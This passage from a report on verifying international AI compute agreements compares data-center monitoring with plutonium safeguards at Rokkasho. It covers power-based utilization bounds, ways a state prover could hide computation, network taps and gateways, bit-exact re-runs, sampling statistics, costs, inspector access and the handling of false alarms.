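| Chip is never in a cold, idle state | 0.059 |

The second condition is a serious obstacle because no verifier can yet observe the clock speed reliably. Without that observation, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. The third condition is an assumption about what a cheating prover would want to compute. All the measurements come from one model of chip, and nobody has worked out the bound for a whole facility, where the prover can choose which chips do which work.

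Baker and colleagues describe how a prover with at least two servers could hide work. Suppose the first server's power readings are consistent with either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and the second server's with either 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually runs 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It can then produce results for everything it declared and keep the other 200 units of work secret. The proposed defense is to reject declarations that assign work to servers this inefficiently.

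Power readings are more useful for identifying the kind of work than for measuring the amount. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that could usually recognize training in simulated readings for a whole facility. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes one that did so with a current sensor on a single chip. Neither result shows how many operations the training involved.

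### A month at a site with 100,000 chips

Take a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, about that of an H100. A 30-day month has 2.59 million seconds, so at peak speed the site could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. Suppose the verifier has checked declared work amounting to 1.04 × 10^26, which would take 40% utilization. The remainder depends on what the utilization really was:

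| True utilization | Operations performed | Operations unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^26 | None |
| 42% | 1.09 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 45% | 1.17 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

An uncertainty of five percentage points in utilization therefore leaves up to 1.3 × 10^25 operations unexplained, or 13 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. To get below the limit, the verifier would have to know utilization to within about 0.4 percentage points, or 0.04 percentage points at a site with a million such chips.

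Rokkasho has the same problem, in that a small percentage of a large flow exceeds the amount of concern. The proportions are surprisingly similar:

| | Rokkasho at full capacity | 100,000 chips at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Flow in a year | 8 tonnes of plutonium | 1.3 × 10^27 operations |
| Amount of concern | 8 kg | 10^24 operations |
| Time for that amount to pass through | 9 hours | 7 hours |
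| Uncertainty in the flow | 1% | 12.5% (5 points out of 40) |
| Uncertainty in a year, in amounts of concern | 10 | About 160 |

The two uncertainties are not strictly comparable, because the 1% is a standard deviation and the five points are only an illustration. But the illustration is not especially pessimistic. If Kimpson and colleagues' lowest bound, 0.059, applied to every chip at this site, it would leave about 1.5 × 10^25 operations a month.

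As with plutonium, the main problem is systematic error. If each chip's utilization estimate had an independent random error of five percentage points, the average across 100,000 chips would be off by less than 0.02 points, far within the limit. But a verifier that overestimates how efficiently a certain program runs will make the same error for every chip that runs it, and adding meters does not correct this.

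The amount of concern is much less certain for computation than for plutonium. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they deliberately chose a low limit. Two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, already exceed it by a factor of four or five. If the limit were 10^26 operations, a prover accumulating 1.3 × 10^25 unexplained operations a month would need nearly eight months to reach it, and compute accounting would look much more useful. But better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same number of operations, so a treaty might have to lower its limit over time, which would make the accounting harder.

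An unexplained remainder also does not prove that anyone trained a secret model, just as plutonium missing from the accounts does not prove theft. The unexplained operations may never have happened, and if they did, the prover would still have had to organize scattered spare capacity into a working training run.

### Why an honest prover's accounts might not balance

The best-understood innocent cause of a discrepancy is repeated work. Training a model involves a forward pass, in which the model processes data, and a backward pass, which uses intermediate results from the forward pass to work out how to adjust the model. Storing and fetching those results can be slower than calculating them again, so developers often discard them and repeat the calculation.

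Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between model operations, which count each calculation once, and hardware operations, which include the repeats. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of work and a backward pass takes two. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from three units to four. If the prover in the example declared 1.04 × 10^26 model operations, its chips would have performed 1.38 × 10^26. Even if the prover was honest, a verifier that ignored the repeats would find 3.5 × 10^25 unexplained operations, 35 times the draft treaty's limit.

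The verifier could allow for repeats, but a prover might then claim more of them than it performed and use the computation left over for secret work. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of hardware operations to model operations. The strictest rule would ban repeats. That would make training considerably less efficient, but it would have little effect when a finished model is answering users' questions, because such work normally involves no repeats.

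Low efficiency causes a similar problem when the verifier counts chip-hours. The 100,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours in a month. If the verifier assumes 45% utilization and an honest prover achieves only 40%, the declared work accounts for 64 million of them. The other 8 million appear to be missing, and they would be enough for 1.3 × 10^25 secret operations. Assuming a lower utilization would prevent this false alarm, but a prover that secretly reached 45% could then use the spare hours unnoticed.

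Baker and colleagues propose using the best utilization achievable in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum, and helping less efficient provers reach it. This help would give a rival valuable technology, although the prover could pay for it out of its savings. They think the amount at stake is limited because developers already commonly reach about 50% in training.

Some variation would remain even with identical software. Meta found that its speed in training Llama 3 varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day because of temperature. In the example above, 1% of the month's work is about 10^24 operations, so ignoring temperature could alone produce a discrepancy as large as the draft treaty's limit. A company may also run its chips below their most efficient rate to answer users faster. If an agreement exempted small customers from data checks, some of the declared work would be known only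 from what those customers reported.

A dishonest prover would want to overstate its declared work so that the excess could account for secret computation. It could declare the same job twice, or pad a program with useless calculations that it never ran. It could also claim that a large model produced answers it had obtained another way with less computation. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicates, inspecting the code, and requiring the prover to reproduce the model's intermediate results. They consider padded programs the hardest of the three tricks to catch.

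### No stock to measure again

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium in solution, some of which can remain in a plant's pipes. Chips are separate objects, like the fuel assemblies in Rokkasho's storage pool, so inspectors can correct a miscount by counting them again.

JNFL can recover and measure plutonium in its yearly cleanout, but computation leaves no comparable material behind. When a chip finishes a calculation, the electricity has turned into heat, and the chip looks the same whatever it computed. A secretly trained model would remain, but only as a file that the prover could copy elsewhere and delete. No detector at the gate could detect it the way neutron counters detect plutonium.

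A gap in the measurements is therefore more serious at a data center than at Rokkasho. When one of Rokkasho's feed cells went dark for two hours in 2023, the IAEA could still consider verifying the fuel in the pool again. In two hours at 40% utilization, 100,000 chips perform about 3 × 10^23 operations, and a million chips perform nearly three times the draft treaty's limit. If the server meters failed, a meter farther upstream would still record the energy used, but not how the chips used it.

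Records can fill part of the gap if the prover commits to them at the time. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The prover could calculate each checkpoint's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and immediately give it to the verifier. The verifier would learn nothing about the model, but could later confirm that a checkpoint was the original. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the verifier supply a fresh number for the prover to build into its work, which would show that the results did not exist before then. They estimate that storing the data from users' requests would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing them.

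Suppose the prover committed to one checkpoint just before a two-hour gap and another just after it. The verifier could re-run a sample of the declared training between them and calculate how many operations the training required. If the chips would have needed at least 115 of the 120 minutes for that work, even at the best realistic utilization, at most five minutes are unexplained. If they could have finished it in 60 minutes, the other hour is unexplained, and no later inspection of the chips can show how the prover used it. Without the commitments, the prover could produce the missing checkpoints on idle chips after the gap and claim to have made them on time.

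## Checking workloads inside the data center

Compute accounting measures only the total amount of computation, which can be the same for permitted and forbidden work. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that uses 100 billion of its internal numbers for each token needs about 1.2 × 10^15 operations to handle 6,000 tokens, whether the customer wants to treat an infection or spread one. Similarly, inspectors at Rokkasho take samples because tank gauges alone cannot show how much plutonium a solution contains.

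Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to sample the work of data centers too. Cankaya argues in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) that a verifier can learn little from totals about compliance with the rules rival governments might agree on, such as a ban on running unapproved models or on using approved ones for fraud. The verifier would need evidence about individual pieces of work. Compute accounting also needs this evidence, because the verifier can subtract only work that it has checked.

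### One record from capture to verdict

In Cankaya's proposal, a customer's question to a model and the model's answer both pass through a network tap, a device that copies the data on a cable without interrupting their flow. The tap divides the data into small groups without interpreting them and calculates a hash of each group, the same kind of short code that could commit a prover to its checkpoints. Only the hashes go to the verifier, which cannot work out the question or the answer from them.

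The prover keeps the original data and a list of what each stretch of traffic contained. An optical splitter, a piece of fused glass fiber that divides a beam of light in two, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends out. The prover can recalculate the hashes from the original data and compare them with this copy to confirm that the tap has sent the verifier nothing but the hashes.

Later, the verifier picks a hash at random and sends it over a one-way link to a trusted cluster in the prover's building. The prover must then supply the question, the answer, the model and the details needed to repeat the work. The cluster contains at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set recalculates the hash, runs the model on the question and compares the result with the recorded answer. It then checks whether the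 agreement allows that model and use.

If the three sets reach the same verdict, it leaves the cluster over a link that both sides can watch. When nothing is wrong, the message may contain only the hash of the record. The check can fail in several ways:

| Problem | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The prover cannot supply data that match the hash | The prover has failed the check |
| The re-run gives a different answer | The declared details may be false or the equipment faulty, so the parties investigate |
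| The sets of computers disagree | No verdict leaves the cluster, and the parties investigate the disagreement |

Cankaya does not specify how to investigate a mismatch, which alone does not show whether somebody cheated or a chip made an error. The procedure matters because the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but dismissing them all would let a cheat blame the equipment. Inspectors have the same difficulty with plutonium missing from the accounts.

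### The gateway device

A tap records the content of messages, but a dishonest prover could hide information elsewhere, such as in a message's technical fields or its timing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway device designed to remove these hidden signals. The device sits where data enter and leave the site. It overwrites the fields that could carry a hidden message, releases data on a fixed schedule and calculates hashes of the content.

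Some of the fields need unpredictable numbers for security. Anyone who chose those numbers alone could hide a message in them, so the parties choose them together. Each picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. If the prover picks 1010 and the verifier picks 0110, the device writes 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1100. Neither side can control the result, and both can use splitters to check that the device uses it.

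The model's answers are harder to deal with. If a re-run cannot reproduce an answer exactly, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a prover could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these differences could carry about 0.1 bits per token. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked equipment failures, by comparison, could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

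The gateway also monitors only what crosses the edge of the site. Secret work could continue inside if its results stayed there or were small enough to leave undetected, so the verifier would still need compute accounting.

Taps on the internal network could help, but the chips exchange far more data with one another than the site exchanges with the outside world. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single internal tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds or less. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya therefore expects internal taps to record random samples of the traffic. Short internal links also often use copper cables, and a simple splitter cannot copy the signal in a copper cable.

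An unmonitored cable would let data bypass the gateway, much as an undeclared pipe at Rokkasho would let nuclear material bypass the instruments. Inspectors would have to check the wiring, control who enters the building, and use sensors to look for radio or sound signals from the servers.

### How many records to check

If a share f of the records is false, a randomly chosen record has a chance of 1 − f of being true. The chance that n such records are all true is (1 − f)^n, so:

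chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are false, checking 300 gives a 26% chance, and the verifier needs to check about 3,000 to reach 95%. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the site, as long as it produces many more records than the verifier checks.

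Sampling could therefore work better in a data center than accountancy does at Rokkasho, where inspectors cannot reliably detect the loss of a thousandth of a year's plutonium from the accounts. At the site with 100,000 chips described earlier, a thousandth of a year's computing is 1.3 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than the draft treaty's limit for a training run. If a thousandth of the records were false, 3,000 checks spread over the year would probably find at least one false record. If re-runs are exact, each one either matches the record or does not, so small measurement errors do not build up over the year.

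The formula holds only if the prover cannot predict which records the verifier will choose and the check recognizes every false record it examines. If the check recognizes only half of them, the 95% in the first example falls to 78%. Every piece of work must also leave a record, because the verifier cannot sample unrecorded work.

The formula also treats all records equally, although a few may matter far more than the rest. Cankaya's overview gives an example of 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day. If 1,000 of those requests asked for help with a weapon, 300 random checks would have only about a one-in-57,000 chance of including any of them. Random checks are much better at catching a prover that runs an unapproved model for many customers. To find rare but dangerous requests, the verifier would need a way to choose which records to check.

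### Getting the same answer twice

An accurate record of a computation can fail a check that re-runs the computation, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, each small number is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together).

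Engineers often treat the resulting differences as random noise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of them are predictable. Repeated runs of a language model gave identical results, down to the last bit, when five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the software
- the model and its number format
- the way the chips divided the work
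- the batch size

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and the prover can record it as one number per step. The exceptions came from software for some compressed models, which has several processors add to the same number in whatever order they finish.

The verifier might not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding in several Nvidia chips. In a test on one part of a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. For a larger model with 100 billion active parameters, Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day would take about three ordinary processors, or at least 30 including the extra work of imitating the rounding. But an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating AI chips would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the real ones. The two estimates may cover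 different things, because Cankaya's program imitates only the arithmetic.

The prover could also change its software to make exact re-runs easier. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) proposes using whole numbers, which different machines add with identical results. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the exact software versions and switches off routines whose results vary, so that a verifier can compare two outputs byte by byte. Some earlier methods of this kind reduced a system's speed by about 20%, but Cankaya notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its V4 model.

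A commenter on Cankaya's overview objected that one unpredictable component in the software can prevent an exact re-run, and that any update may introduce one. After Cankaya described the tests, the commenter accepted that the burden was smaller than expected for finished models but maintained that training was different.

Training, which Cankaya's tests did not cover, is harder to repeat because each step depends on the one before and the chips continually combine their results. Some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, but leading developers already prefer repeatable alternatives. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the training between two neighboring checkpoints chosen at random and accepting a close match.

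A prover might construct records that pass the test, so a close match does not prove that the training happened as declared. One defense is to make the prover start from random values and use its training data in a random order, so that it cannot prepare convincing records in advance. Researchers have done only limited tests of such defenses. A fixed random order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

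Cankaya suggests beginning with finished models and relying on audits of newly trained ones until better methods are ready. This would leave a serious gap in an agreement like the draft treaty, which mainly limits training.

### The trusted cluster and the Rokkasho laboratory

The trusted cluster would analyze samples where they were taken, as Rokkasho's on-site laboratory does. The hash would protect a record better than the laboratory's sensors protect a sample, because the sensors track only the container, while a matching hash shows that the data are exactly those that passed the tap.

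The hash would bind a prover before anyone chose the record, just as JNFL has to declare its results before it sees the IAEA's. For fast computers that the verifier does not fully trust, Cankaya adds a simpler trusted device that gives them the question but withholds the recorded answer, so they cannot copy it.

Separate computers would also avoid the risk, present in Rokkasho's joint laboratory, that one faulty instrument gives everyone a wrong result. This works only if the computers do not share a flaw, so they would have to come from different suppliers, and much of their software would have to differ too.

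Speed matters less than at the laboratory because stored data do not evaporate or decay. The verifier could recheck records years later with better software. But the threat of being caught would deter a prover less if the result came after the prover had gained what it wanted.

The biggest difference is that the data center's sample is secret. A few milliliters of plutonium solution reveal little that JNFL needs to hide. To re-run a record, the cluster needs a customer's private question and the complete model, which may be among the most valuable things the prover owns. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from the cluster could matter. The cluster might occupy only three server racks, so it should at least be easier to guard than the whole data center.

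Baker and colleagues describe an alternative outside the data center. The verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the prover would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and check everyone who left. A shared cluster of this kind would mean fewer places to guard, but secret data would have to travel to it.

Specialists in nuclear arms control faced a similar problem because a warhead's radiation can reveal secrets about its design. They built measuring systems that analyze the readings internally and show inspectors only whether the warhead passed. In this respect, two of these systems, CIVET and TRIS, are closer precedents for the trusted cluster than Rokkasho's laboratory is.

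Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for the verifier's computers to handle secret data. These cryptographic proofs let the prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. Cankaya's overview cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, three chips could produce about 300 proofs a day. Much larger models would take longer, and the proofs work with whole numbers, so they do not easily reproduce the rounding of ordinary AI chips.

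An accurate record can still describe forbidden work. Checking a model against an approved list is simple, but deciding whether a conversation about a virus is medical research or weapons work requires judgment. Cankaya proposes using AI models as inspectors. If they wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, 3,000 checks a day would produce about three false alarms. Readers of the overview warned that a cheat could hide among these alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. Cankaya acknowledges that someone must measure the false alarm rate before anyone relies on the system.

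### Shared devices or separate ones

The parties would also have to decide whether to share their monitoring devices. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that everyone could trust. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitored the data going in and out. This processor could sign a statement that a training run had stayed below a limit, or block forbidden work. The design would be public, and any tampering would erase the secret keys. According to the paper, several technical problems remain, and early versions may have to compromise on security.

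Another option is to use security features built into the AI chips. Secure boot, for example, is meant to let a chip run only approved system software. Baker and colleagues think such features could give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they doubt that current versions are secure enough. Manufacturers tend to put speed first, they cannot repair some flaws after production, and a rival government may not trust the features anyway. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features in 2024, according to Intel.

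The gateway design needs no shared chip. Each party relies on its own processors and watches the other's through optical splitters. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, which they can inspect or take to a laboratory. Cankaya points out that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with very simple devices. Researchers have also shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by slightly changing its materials, without adding circuits that an inspector could find.

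Rokkasho's costly experience with shared instruments is another reason to use separate devices. But separate processors at a data center would still depend on the prover's building and cables. If two processors gave different results, neither party could prove which was wrong, so a third party's equipment would be especially useful.

### What exists so far

Most of the individual parts have been built in some form, but usually for a different purpose or on a much smaller scale:

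| Part | Built or tested | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, including 60 devices at the German stock exchange's Frankfurt site | Taps that can withstand a hostile government |
| Removal of hidden signals | A working device from Rice University that relies on one trusted owner | A version that two rivals can both trust |
| Gateway device | A software simulation | The physical device |
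| Exact re-runs of finished models | Tests on several models and types of Nvidia chip | Routine checks across a large site |
| Exact re-runs of training | Repeatable software at some developers | Independent checks of a complete large training run |
| Trusted cluster | Related systems for checking warheads | A cluster with computers from three parties |
| Security processor for AI chips | Simpler security features in commercial chips | A tamper-proof version that rival states accept |

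The gateway simulation handled about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialized hardware to close this gap, since existing devices can rewrite traffic at that speed. They want security specialists to attack the complete design before anyone relies on it. For a first trial, they suggest connecting one AI server to a gateway and using another server to check its work.

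## Building, paying for and operating monitoring at data centers

Most of this equipment would have to go into data centers that are already running or that companies are building now. The IAEA had much more time at Rokkasho, where it began preparing in 1987 and JNFL did not process spent fuel until 2006.

### How quickly data centers change

xAI said that it built its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024 by converting an old factory. A very large site on open land takes longer, but Amazon started building at New Carlisle in 2024, and by November 2026 the site could draw more than a gigawatt. The committee that approves shared instruments at J-MOX usually meets twice a year. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the record for the largest AI data center would grow by about 80% between two such meetings.

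Companies also replace the chips often. In 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. If a site with 100,000 chips replaces them evenly over five years, its staff install about 55 new chips a day. Rokkasho's tanks stay in place for the life of the plant, but inspectors at a data center would have to keep updating their chip count and rechecking the wiring.

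An advantage of replacing chips frequently is that a monitoring feature left out of one generation can be included in the next. Inspectors at a reprocessing plant can't add equipment to a process cell once it is sealed.

Researchers disagree about how soon monitoring could be ready. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya wants equipment that can be deployed within weeks or months, which rules out waiting for new chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. By then, a site might have replaced most of its current chips.

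### Adding monitoring to existing sites

An agreement that covered only new data centers would leave out every chip already in use, which is the main argument for retrofitting existing sites. The easiest place to start is the edge of the site. All traffic to and from the outside world passes through a few fiber cables, which engineers can tap without touching the servers.

Tokai's poor experience with retrofitting applies only partly to data centers, because radiation kept people away from much of that plant, whereas technicians walk into data center halls every day. Shutting down to install equipment need not lose much computing either. If the chips last five years, a three-day shutdown loses about 0.16% of the computing they could do in that time.

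Retrofitting is much harder inside the site, partly because of the copper cables. Cankaya describes two ways to tap them. A switch manufacturer could redesign its chips to copy the traffic, or engineers could insert a device that reads each signal and sends it on. The second method adds about 60 billionths of a second at every step, which matters when thousands of chips are waiting for one another. Either method would need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

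Splitting an optical signal is simpler, but each split takes some of the light. Engineers still have to find out whether the fastest links can tolerate the loss without extra amplifiers. Some sites also send storage traffic and outside traffic through the same switches, so inspectors would have more paths to cover.

If monitoring is retrofitted, inspectors also cannot see the site under construction. They can open a cabinet or lift a floor panel, but a cable inside a concrete wall is as hard to find as a hidden pipe at Rokkasho.

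### Leaving room in new sites

A company could reserve space for a trusted cluster, leave empty cable routes to it, and leave room for electricity meters on every branch of the power supply. It could also keep the outside, storage and chip-to-chip networks physically separate, which Cankaya says would give inspectors fewer paths to cover. These features would outlast several generations of chips, but taps for the fastest internal links might need replacing whenever the network does.

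Some of this work would also protect the owner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites that use strict partitions and one-way data links to protect AI models from theft by hostile states. According to RAND, developers can build them now with proven technology. They are designed for security, not treaty inspection, but a site with few, well-guarded connections would also be easier to inspect.

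The drawback is that nobody knows what a future agreement will require, just as the IAEA could not say early on what changes it needed at Rokkasho. A company might reserve too small a room or pay for cable routes that nobody uses. An owner that plans routes for inspectors' cables can also plan a hidden route around them, so somebody would still have to check the building during construction.

That check would have to start before any agreement exists, because a site can be built in less time than it takes to negotiate a treaty. As a stopgap, the owner could scan each room with a laser before closing the walls and give an outside body a hash of the scan. Inspectors could later confirm that nobody had altered the file, although they would have to trust that the owner had scanned everything.

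Reserving space for monitoring equipment in new data centers seems worthwhile because empty conduit is cheap and late changes at Rokkasho were expensive. But existing sites would still need to be retrofitted to be monitored.

### What monitoring would cost

In the system overview, Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept monitoring only if it costs less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. In the research note on network taps, the estimated cost is less than 0.01% of the data center's upfront cost for taps at the edge of a site, and about 0.2% to 1.5% for taps on the internal optical links.

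Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and each costs $40,000 with its share of the server and network, for a total of $4 billion. The ideal target allows $40 million for monitoring. If the building's other costs are ignored, edge taps would cost less than $400,000, and internal taps between $8 million and $60 million.

These estimates leave out people. Keeping one guard post staffed around the clock takes about five people. Ten posts would need 50, and at $150,000 a year each, they would cost $37.5 million over the five-year life of the chips:

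| Chips at the site | Value of the hardware | Ten guard posts for five years, as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $400 million | 9.4% |
| 100,000 | $4 billion | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | $40 billion | 0.1% |

The largest site would probably need more guard posts and the smallest fewer. At the middle site, guards alone could use up nearly the whole ideal budget, leaving little for inspectors, repairs or the trusted cluster.

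Rokkasho is hard to compare directly because the parties do not seem to have published the total cost of its safeguards. The plant itself cost $22 billion to build, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). At that price, Cankaya's targets would be $220 million and $2.2 billion.

The Nuclear Material Control Center's budget gives a rough idea of the running costs. It was about 3.93 billion yen in fiscal 2024, or $26 million at 150 yen to the dollar, according to the Center's brochure (2025). That is about 0.12% of Rokkasho's construction cost per year, or 2.4% over 20 years. But the budget covers the whole country, not just Rokkasho, and excludes the IAEA's spending and most of what JNFL spends on measurements and accounts, so it cannot show whether Rokkasho's safeguards would have met either target.

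The parties shared the cost of the safeguards, and JNFL paid a large part of it. Customers of Japan's power companies ultimately paid for the plant through a surcharge on their electricity bills. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the utilities owe a reprocessing fee every year whether or not the plant operates.

AI companies have no such surcharge, and their customers can switch to a competitor. A developer would be at a disadvantage if it were the only one paying for monitoring, but the cost would matter less if an agreement required all large developers to pay it. One commenter on the overview warned that the slowdown from making every computation repeatable could cost far more than the equipment, and that both honest and forbidden work would then move to unmonitored chips.

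### From one plant to many sites

Rokkasho is a single plant, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover many data centers. The table shows why small ones would be expensive to guard.

The number of sites that need inspection depends partly on whether developers can train one model across several of them. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that they can do so with little loss of efficiency, which means small data centers need inspection too. Cankaya replied to a reader of the overview that the next very large sites will probably make this kind of training unnecessary. If developers did it anyway, inspectors could treat each site as a separate unit and randomly sample the traffic between sites.

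An agreement could also reduce the number of sites. The draft treaty, for example, would ban all but the smallest unmonitored clusters, which would force owners to move their chips into fewer places. That would lower the cost of guards, but many businesses and universities would have to give up their own machines.

Random checks look cheaper to expand. Cankaya's overview estimates that with current zero-knowledge proofs, 100 chips could check about 11,000 requests a day to a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's work broke the rules. Those 100 chips would be 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, and a larger fleet would need the same number of checks.

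However, that holds only if the verifier wants to detect secret work above a certain percentage of the total. A limit on training is a fixed number of operations. At one site with 100,000 chips, 3,000 checks a year would probably reveal a violation just above the draft treaty's limit. Across 20 such sites, the same amount of secret work would be only one part in 20,000 of the total, and the verifier would need about 60,000 checks a year to have the same chance of finding it. The number of checks therefore grows in proportion to the computing power, though the checks would still be a small part of the total cost.

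### Would the host let inspectors in?

Japan was an unusually willing host. It paid for much of the LASCAR forum, shared a laboratory with the IAEA and lent the agency staff. Even so, Ehinger and Johnson warn that a state and operator must commit to a long negotiation before they can agree on an approach.

AI proposals assume much less trust. Cankaya's overview assumes that the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to hide violations, and that the verifier is a rival government working with all of its own to steal models, code and training data. Each country would probably inspect the other's data centers while opening its own. Japan did not face this arrangement, because the IAEA inspects it without being inspected in return. Reciprocity gives each side a reason to grant the access it wants from the other, but also a reason to ask for less.

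Cankaya argues that physical access can make up for immature technology. Nobody can yet prove that a rival's chip contains no hidden flaw, and seals that reliably reveal tampering by a powerful state may never exist. But a person can still see whether a cable runs as planned. The overview therefore calls for constant monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables to the taps, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Inspectors would also examine randomly selected components.

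A government might well refuse, because states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It would be most severe at data centers that armies and intelligence agencies also use. A guard could also be a spy, so Cankaya proposes teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. That would reduce the risk, but a security service might not think it enough to protect a model that may be worth billions of dollars.

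Rivals have accepted a similar arrangement before. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of checking missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Under it, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gate, but did not work on the production lines.

A similar compromise is possible at a data center. Inspectors could watch the perimeter and the few cables that leave the site, and stay out of the server halls most of the time. This would be enough for taps at the edge, but inspectors would still have to go inside sometimes to count chips, install internal taps or look after a trusted cluster. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would make those visits easier to accept.

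Japan also had something to gain, because its nuclear trade depended on safeguards. If companies could buy the best chips only for monitored sites, they would have a similar reason to cooperate. Operators of military data centers seem likely to refuse even then, and an agreement that exempted those sites would leave an obvious place for secret work.

### When an alarm has an innocent explanation

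If the prover's data do not match a recorded hash, the verifier cannot tell from the mismatch whether someone replaced the whole record or a cosmic ray flipped one bit in memory. Re-running a job can also fail because the checking software mishandles an unusual case, and that failure does not reveal its cause either.

This weakens deterrence. Cankaya's overview relies on a simple condition, that cheating does not pay if

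chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose the gain from cheating is 10, the penalty if caught is 100 and the chance of detection is 50%. The expected penalty is 50, so the prover should not cheat. But if the prover can pass off nine out of ten detected violations as faults, the expected penalty falls to 5, which is less than the gain. Cankaya also warns against the opposite mistake of escalating on ambiguous technical evidence, citing the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

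The overview proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its typical false alarms look like. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of steps, each with more disclosure than the last, that ends by attributing the alarm to either error or malice. Cankaya leaves the steps themselves open and asks readers what nuclear, chemical and biological inspections could contribute. One possible sequence for a failed re-run would be:

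| Step | What it could explain | What the prover reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check on all three parties' computers | A passing error in the trusted cluster | Nothing new |
| Check other records from the same server | A faulty chip, which should spoil unrelated jobs too | More records, but only inside the cluster |
| Run a known job on that server | A fault that is still present | Access to one machine |
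| Let the third party examine the original data | A mistake in the checking software | Confidential data, to one outsider |

Each step would need a deadline, because a dispute can last longer than the few months in which a developer could finish training a model. The dispute over 69 kg of plutonium at Tokai's fuel plant lasted for years.

Some alarms would remain unexplained, because a bit that flips once leaves no trace. Cankaya suggests agreeing on a limit for faults and treating any beyond it as suspicious. The limit is meant to protect the prover, since the verifier's equipment could be designed to fail and leak one bit of secret information each time. It could also restrict how often the prover can dismiss an alarm as a random fault.

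Suppose the verifier makes a million checks a year and one in 100,000 fails because of a fault. That gives about ten failures a year, and an honest prover would exceed a budget of 18 failures in fewer than one year in 100. A cheating prover could add about eight failures a year and usually stay within the budget. If the verifier checks one record in a million, those eight failures correspond to about eight million false records.

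How much that matters depends on the rule. At the site with 100,000 chips, eight millionths of a year's computing is about 10^22 operations, a hundredth of the draft treaty's limit for a training run, but eight million requests for help with fraud or weapons would be a serious violation. The example also assumes a low fault rate, and a commenter on the overview argued that no procedure, however carefully negotiated, can attribute alarms more reliably than the detector's error rate allows.

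### No agreement requires the equipment yet

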